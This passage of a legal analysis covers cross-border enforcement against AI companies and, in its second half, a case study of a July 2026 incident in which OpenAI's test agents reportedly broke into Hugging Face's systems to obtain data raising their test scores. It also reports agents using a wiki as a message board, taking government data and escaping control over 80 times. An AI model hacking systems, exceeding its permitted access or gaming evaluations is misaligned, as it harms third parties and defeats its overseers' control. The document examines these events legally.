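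The applicant could report the false statement to the police, since defamation is a crime in Belgium and France. But the authorities can demand the content of communications, or data about their transmission, only for certain listed offences or crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. Ordinary defamation is unlikely to qualify, so the authorities could find out who held an account but not what the model wrote. They could also demand the model's output if an outsider had hacked the Indian firm's agent, because attacks on information systems are on the list.

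The Singapore reseller may also be out of reach if it has few European users. The Californian company is easier to reach if it has an EU office. However, Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, warns that a valid European order does not necessarily make disclosure lawful under American law. The company can raise the conflict, and a court must then weigh the two countries' interests. An order to preserve the data usually avoids the problem because the company discloses nothing. Authorities have begun to issue orders, though Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) noted in September that some EU countries were still adopting the necessary national laws.

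### Deleted logs and conflicting laws

The log may be deleted before any of these procedures ends. Model companies have commonly kept API requests and answers for about 30 days. If the Californian company logged the false report on 15 September and follows that schedule, it had deleted the text by about 15 October. A company has a month to reply to a GDPR access request, and a foreign letter of request can take far longer.

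A letter warning the company of a lawsuit is urgent. An American court can penalise a company for losing electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit in which they would matter, though the duty to preserve records is weaker for a company that is not a likely defendant. Courts can also stop routine deletion. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API answers that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. The general duty to retain new data ended in September 2025.

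Secrecy laws can also obstruct a request. A French statute forbids sending commercial documents abroad as evidence in foreign proceedings except through a treaty procedure. If the applicant sued in California, the employer in Lyon could cite this law when asked for its file. American courts may order disclosure anyway, as the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987), and the employer would then have to break one country's law or the other's. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. If the log is not about to expire, these conflicts are a good reason to use the treaty procedure from the start.

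### Getting another country to recognise a judgment

A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others under Brussels I bis without separate court approval, even if the defendant is based outside the EU. The applicant could use a Belgian judgment against the Indian firm to have a French bailiff seize money that a customer in Paris owes the firm.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make court judgments easier to enforce in other countries. It has applied between the EU, except Denmark, and the UK since July 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and India and Singapore have not joined. The Convention excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which many claims over AI outputs involve. It also excludes administrative matters, so it does not cover regulators' fines.

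The applicant might argue that passing inaccurate data to two companies is a data protection matter rather than a privacy matter. Even if she succeeded, the Convention would probably not help her. For torts, it accepts the place of the harmful act as a sufficient link only for death, physical injury or damage to tangible property. Her loss is financial, so she would need another link, for example that the defendant had argued the case in Belgium without contesting jurisdiction.

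English common law similarly recognises a foreign judgment for money only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. If the London agency ignored a Belgian lawsuit, the claimant could win there and still be unable to collect in England. A Belgian court may be the most convenient for her, but she should first find out whether the agency has money in the EU.

American courts often enforce foreign judgments for money, but the SPEECH Act of 2010 restricts enforcement of defamation judgments. The claimant must show that the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or that the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also meet American constitutional standards. The Act may still apply if the case is presented as a GDPR claim, because it also covers similar claims that a false statement damaged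 someone's reputation. If the applicant wants money from the Californian company's accounts in the United States, she would probably do better to sue it in California.

### The unpaid Clearview fines

Regulators have an even harder task than private claimants, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Clearview AI, which the UK's Upper Tribunal held to be within data protection law, shows how little a large fine can achieve:

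| Country | Fine |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million |
| Greece | €20 million |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million |
| Total | €95.7 million |

The figures come from Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025), CPO Magazine, GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* and Fortune (2024). The campaign group noyb claims that Clearview has paid none of these fines, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*.

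Clearview appears to have no office, assets or representative in the EU (Solomon, 2025), and European regulators cannot seize its property in America. Three years after fining the company, the Italian regulator was still asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to help notify it officially.

The fines may still have some effect. CPO Magazine considers them a growing barrier to opening a business in the EU. The Dutch regulator also warned that it could fine organisations that used Clearview, and it can collect from them. noyb has filed a criminal complaint, which could put Clearview's managers at risk if they travelled to Europe. A company that earns money from European customers has much more to lose than Clearview.

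### American resistance to foreign regulators

Some American companies and officials have challenged foreign regulators' authority. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida found that the video platform Rumble and Trump's media company did not have to obey a Brazilian judge's orders to remove accounts, because nobody had served the orders through the proper treaty channels. That August, the FTC's chairman warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws could break American law.

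The message board 4chan sued the British regulator Ofcom in Washington the same month. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October for failing to answer information requests, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. In November, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive about the company's dealings with foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports the chairman's concern that rules in the EU, the UK and Brazil could limit what Americans can say on AI platforms.

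The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the United States refused visas to a former EU commissioner and four other Europeans whom it accused of censorship. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The American objection has some force when a company applies one policy worldwide, because a European rule may then change what people in Texas can read. It is much weaker against an order that covers only users in the EU, which is all EU law required in *Google v. CNIL*. It also has little bearing on the applicant's claim, which concerns one false allegation about a private person. Compensating her would not restrict anybody else's speech.

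### Market access, payments and cloud services

If a foreign company won't obey, a state can put pressure on businesses that the company needs, most directly by restricting the company's access to the market. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 after users made sexualised images of real people with it. They restored access after promises of stronger safeguards. In the DeepSeek case, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content so that they would consider removing it from their German stores.

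Enforcement can also work through payment companies. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising businesses to stop serving a website that breaks the Act. Losing a cloud supplier can affect an AI company even more, since it cannot answer requests without computers. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services.

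The argument for these measures is that they work where fines don't, but there are serious objections. A cloud supplier that cuts off the Singapore reseller also cuts off all the reseller's innocent customers. Intermediaries may act on a regulator's request without a hearing, much as payment companies stopped donations to WikiLeaks in 2010 after political pressure. If every country used its influence over global suppliers this way, a company might have to follow the strictest country's rules everywhere.

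Blocking is also easy to get around in a chain. If Belgium blocked the Californian company's website, the Indian firm would still reach the model through Singapore. These measures are best kept for serious, continuing harm and imposed by a court order that the company can contest.

For a single claim of €60,000, the applicant needs a more limited measure. If the employer in Lyon owes the London agency a €12,000 recruitment fee, she could use a French judgment against the agency to seize that debt. An EU procedure can also freeze a defendant's bank accounts in several EU countries before the defendant moves the money. Neither measure affects the defendant's other customers.

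### From whom could the applicant collect?

The table ranks the companies by how easily she could collect if she won, not by how strong her case is.

| Rank | Defendant | Best way to collect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer, Lyon | A French or Belgian judgment, which a bailiff in France can enforce | Few, unless it is insolvent |
| 2 | Recruitment agency, London | An English judgment, or an EU one against money in the EU | England may not recognise an EU judgment if the agency did not take part |
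| 3 | Model company, California | A Californian judgment, or an EU one against its European income | The SPEECH Act, if she brings a European judgment to America |
| 4 | Background-check firm, India | An English High Court judgment, or an EU one against debts its EU customers owe | Slow enforcement in India |
| 5 | Reseller, Singapore | A Singapore judgment | It may have few assets or an unknown owner |

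India treats the UK as a "reciprocating territory", so its courts can enforce an English High Court judgment against the Indian firm like one of their own. Belgium and France do not have that status, so she would have to bring a new lawsuit in India based on a Belgian or French judgment.

The employer is the easiest to collect from, but she has a stronger case against the London agency, which is nearly as easy to collect from. If the agency has no money in the EU, she should probably sue it in England and ask the court to add the Indian firm as a defendant. If both are liable under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can collect the whole sum from the agency.

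## How several authorities responded to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. American states, a nonprofit and the EU then pursued OpenAI under different laws. We can test the procedure on this real incident, though it is simpler in one way than the false fraud conviction because OpenAI ran both the model and the agents.

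### The victims and the source of the attack

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Another lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents broke in to get data that would raise their test scores.

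Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI counted four victims in total.

California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, an account the state attributes to OpenAI itself. If that account is right, OpenAI did not find the attack in its records until Hugging Face gave it a reason to search them. More damagingly, the state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were misusing other people's systems.

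OpenAI accepts that its agents hacked Hugging Face. It disputes the legal claims, and by early December no court or regulator appeared to have decided whether the company had broken any law.

| Action | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Connecting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's subpoena | Announced 24 August | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Consumers in Alabama |
| Nonprofit's lawsuit | 29 September | California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws | OpenAI's base and conduct in California |
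| EU requests about incidents | Reported from 9 October | AI Act | OpenAI's EU business and effects in the EU |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition | OpenAI's base and conduct in California, and danger to the public |

### Alabama's subpoena

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes their complaint that the company had tested its model without adequate safeguards. They told OpenAI to keep its records and stop the tests. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim it had not expected legal proceedings, even though the letter was not a court order.

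Alabama's Attorney General then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under section 8-19-9 of the state's code. Its 16 requests require OpenAI to identify every network and account involved, produce evidence of anyone's losses, and hand over documents regardless of where it keeps them. The subpoena is addressed to OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco, but defines "OpenAI" to include five other named entities and their affiliates.

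Alabama's connection is less direct than California's. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law and poses a continuing risk to Alabama's citizens. A risk that people in every state share is a weak reason for Alabama in particular to act. The state would have a better case if OpenAI had sold its products to Alabamians with misleading assurances about safety.

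If OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama would probably need a court to enforce the subpoena. OpenAI could object that the test and the attack on a company both happened outside Alabama. Alabama could rely on *Ford* to answer that the investigation relates to products OpenAI sells in the state. That answer supports the requests about safety measures better than the requests about every victim's losses.

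### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation and does not seek damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to it.

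The choice of court is straightforward because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. The location of Hugging Face's servers should not matter much, because California's computer-access law treats anyone who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another as having accessed it in both.

LASST's main difficulty is that only the owner or lessee of an affected computer can seek compensation under the computer-access law, and the hack affected someone else's computers. LASST therefore sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge business practices that break another statute if they have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, provided that the spending was separate from the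 cost of the lawsuit.

LASST must also show that OpenAI knowingly accessed the computers. LASST cites the California statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that statute does not establish what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face could therefore help its defense, even though California uses the same account as evidence of poor monitoring. LASST could reply that OpenAI knew enough from earlier incidents, but proving this would depend on OpenAI's internal records.

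### California's lawsuit

Standing is not a problem for California's own lawsuit, which the Attorney General filed on 16 November. The lawsuit appears to be the first by an American state over the incident, according to the BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The first of the state's two claims is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, which in California means a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says the testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, so it would reject a defense that a break-in at one company is a private wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

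The second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. To assess this claim, the court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without deciding whether AI testing in general is too dangerous.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up related profits. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total would depend on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people who received a misleading assurance.

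OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also cites stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they do not address the claim that earlier assurances were false.

The defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but Alabama addressed its subpoena to a different company. As in the Ontario copyright case, a claimant still has to work out which company in the group did what.

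### Two sets of EU information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It has since sent requests for several purposes, which news reports sometimes combine.

The EU's AI Office sent its general requests for information first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on what they covered. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

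Reports conflict on whether OpenAI received a general request. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI among the recipients, along with Anthropic and Google. But Virkkunen named no companies and said that the AI Office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission described its contact with OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms. The evidence that OpenAI received a general request in August is therefore weak.

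The requests about incidents came later. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

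Virkkunen also gave a speech that day, which some coverage treats as confirmation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that she did not name the companies. The topics she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match the August requests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson who gave firmer confirmation. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. These questions may have been a follow-up to the October requests or a fuller description of them.

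Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The AI Act allows the Commission to test a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for giving misleading answers.

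### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI's strongest objection to an EU investigation is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to that work. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. His comments appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

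The Act's definitions support Scannell's view. As Huxiu explains, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The duties to assess risks and report serious incidents fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, so they seem to apply only after a release, which had not happened.

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

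The comparison is a reason to regulate the test, but it does not show that any existing rule does so. The AI Act has no general effects test like South Korea's. Its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The output rule does not help much either, because it does not mention general-purpose models.

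The Commission has a better argument based on the models OpenAI already sells in the EU. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce possible risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's later development as part of the same life cycle. If the agents ran on a new version of a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's existing duties covered the test. If they ran on an entirely new model that OpenAI had never offered in the EU, Scannell's reading is more convincing.

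The answer may therefore depend on how the tested models were technically related to the released ones. OpenAI could also cite timing to resist a fine for what it did in July, though not for a failure that continued into August. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until after the July attack.

OpenAI has already submitted an incident report to the Commission about a different case, in which its agents used a small wiki as a message board. That report does not settle the dispute, because a company may file one as a precaution without accepting that the law required it.

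### Which other countries could act?

California's complaint also covers earlier incidents, including some abroad. Most of the countries concerned, including France, Germany, Austria and Australia, have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to be able to prosecute computer crimes committed in its territory. Under the convention's explanatory report, these include attacks from abroad on computers in that territory.

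*Germany or Austria.* Researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to DseWiki in May and June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, calls it a German programming wiki, but Cornelißen places it in Graz, Austria. The site's language would give Germany little basis for jurisdiction, so an investigator should find out who runs the site and where its servers are. Prosecutors would also have to show that editing the wiki was illegal, which is harder if anyone could edit it.

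*Australia.* California alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. If so, Australia has an especially strong claim to jurisdiction because the computers and data belonged to its government. Australian criminal law also covers computer offences committed from abroad if the result occurs in Australia.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. The agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It is based in San Francisco, so California has the most direct connection. People everywhere read Wikipedia, but a brief outage would be a weak reason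 for every country to claim jurisdiction.

*France.* French criminal law covers an online offence against a person who lives in France or a company with its head office there. Hugging Face's head office is in New York, so France would have a stronger claim to jurisdiction if the attack had harmed its French subsidiary or users in France. On 31 July the head of Hugging Face said it should be possible to sue the companies behind such AI systems, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026). But Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly pursue a claim, according to Huxiu.

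Even with jurisdiction, prosecutors in any of these countries would have to prove intent, because the convention's offences require it, as does the main American hacking law. A civil negligence claim would not require proof of intent. OpenAI has customers and offices in Europe, so a European judgment against it would be easier to collect than the fines against Clearview.

### What a longer chain would change

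Suppose instead that the Indian firm in the example had run the agents, using a Californian model reached through the Singapore reseller. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to the firm's computers, but matching the attack to the model's outputs would have required records from three companies in three countries.

OpenAI could search its own records for other victims, and California reports that it has warned dozens of organisations. In the longer chain, the model company could not have compiled a list of victims because it would not know what each customer's agents did with its answers. The firm running the agents could have compiled one only if it had recorded their actions.

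Responsibility would also be harder to establish. OpenAI cannot blame a customer, because it chose the task, the model and the safeguards. The Indian firm could blame the model, the model company could blame the firm's instructions, and each could blame the reseller's settings. A California court could still hear a claim against the model company, but the claimant would need a separate basis for suing the other two there.

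The AI Act question might be easier. If the model company already sold the model in the EU, it could not rely on the exemption for models under test. The Commission would still have to show that the company had neglected its own duties, since a customer's attack alone would not prove that.

One disadvantage of a single operator is that investigators must rely on it for nearly all the internal evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a longer chain, a reseller or customer might have copies of the missing records and might hand them over to avoid blame.
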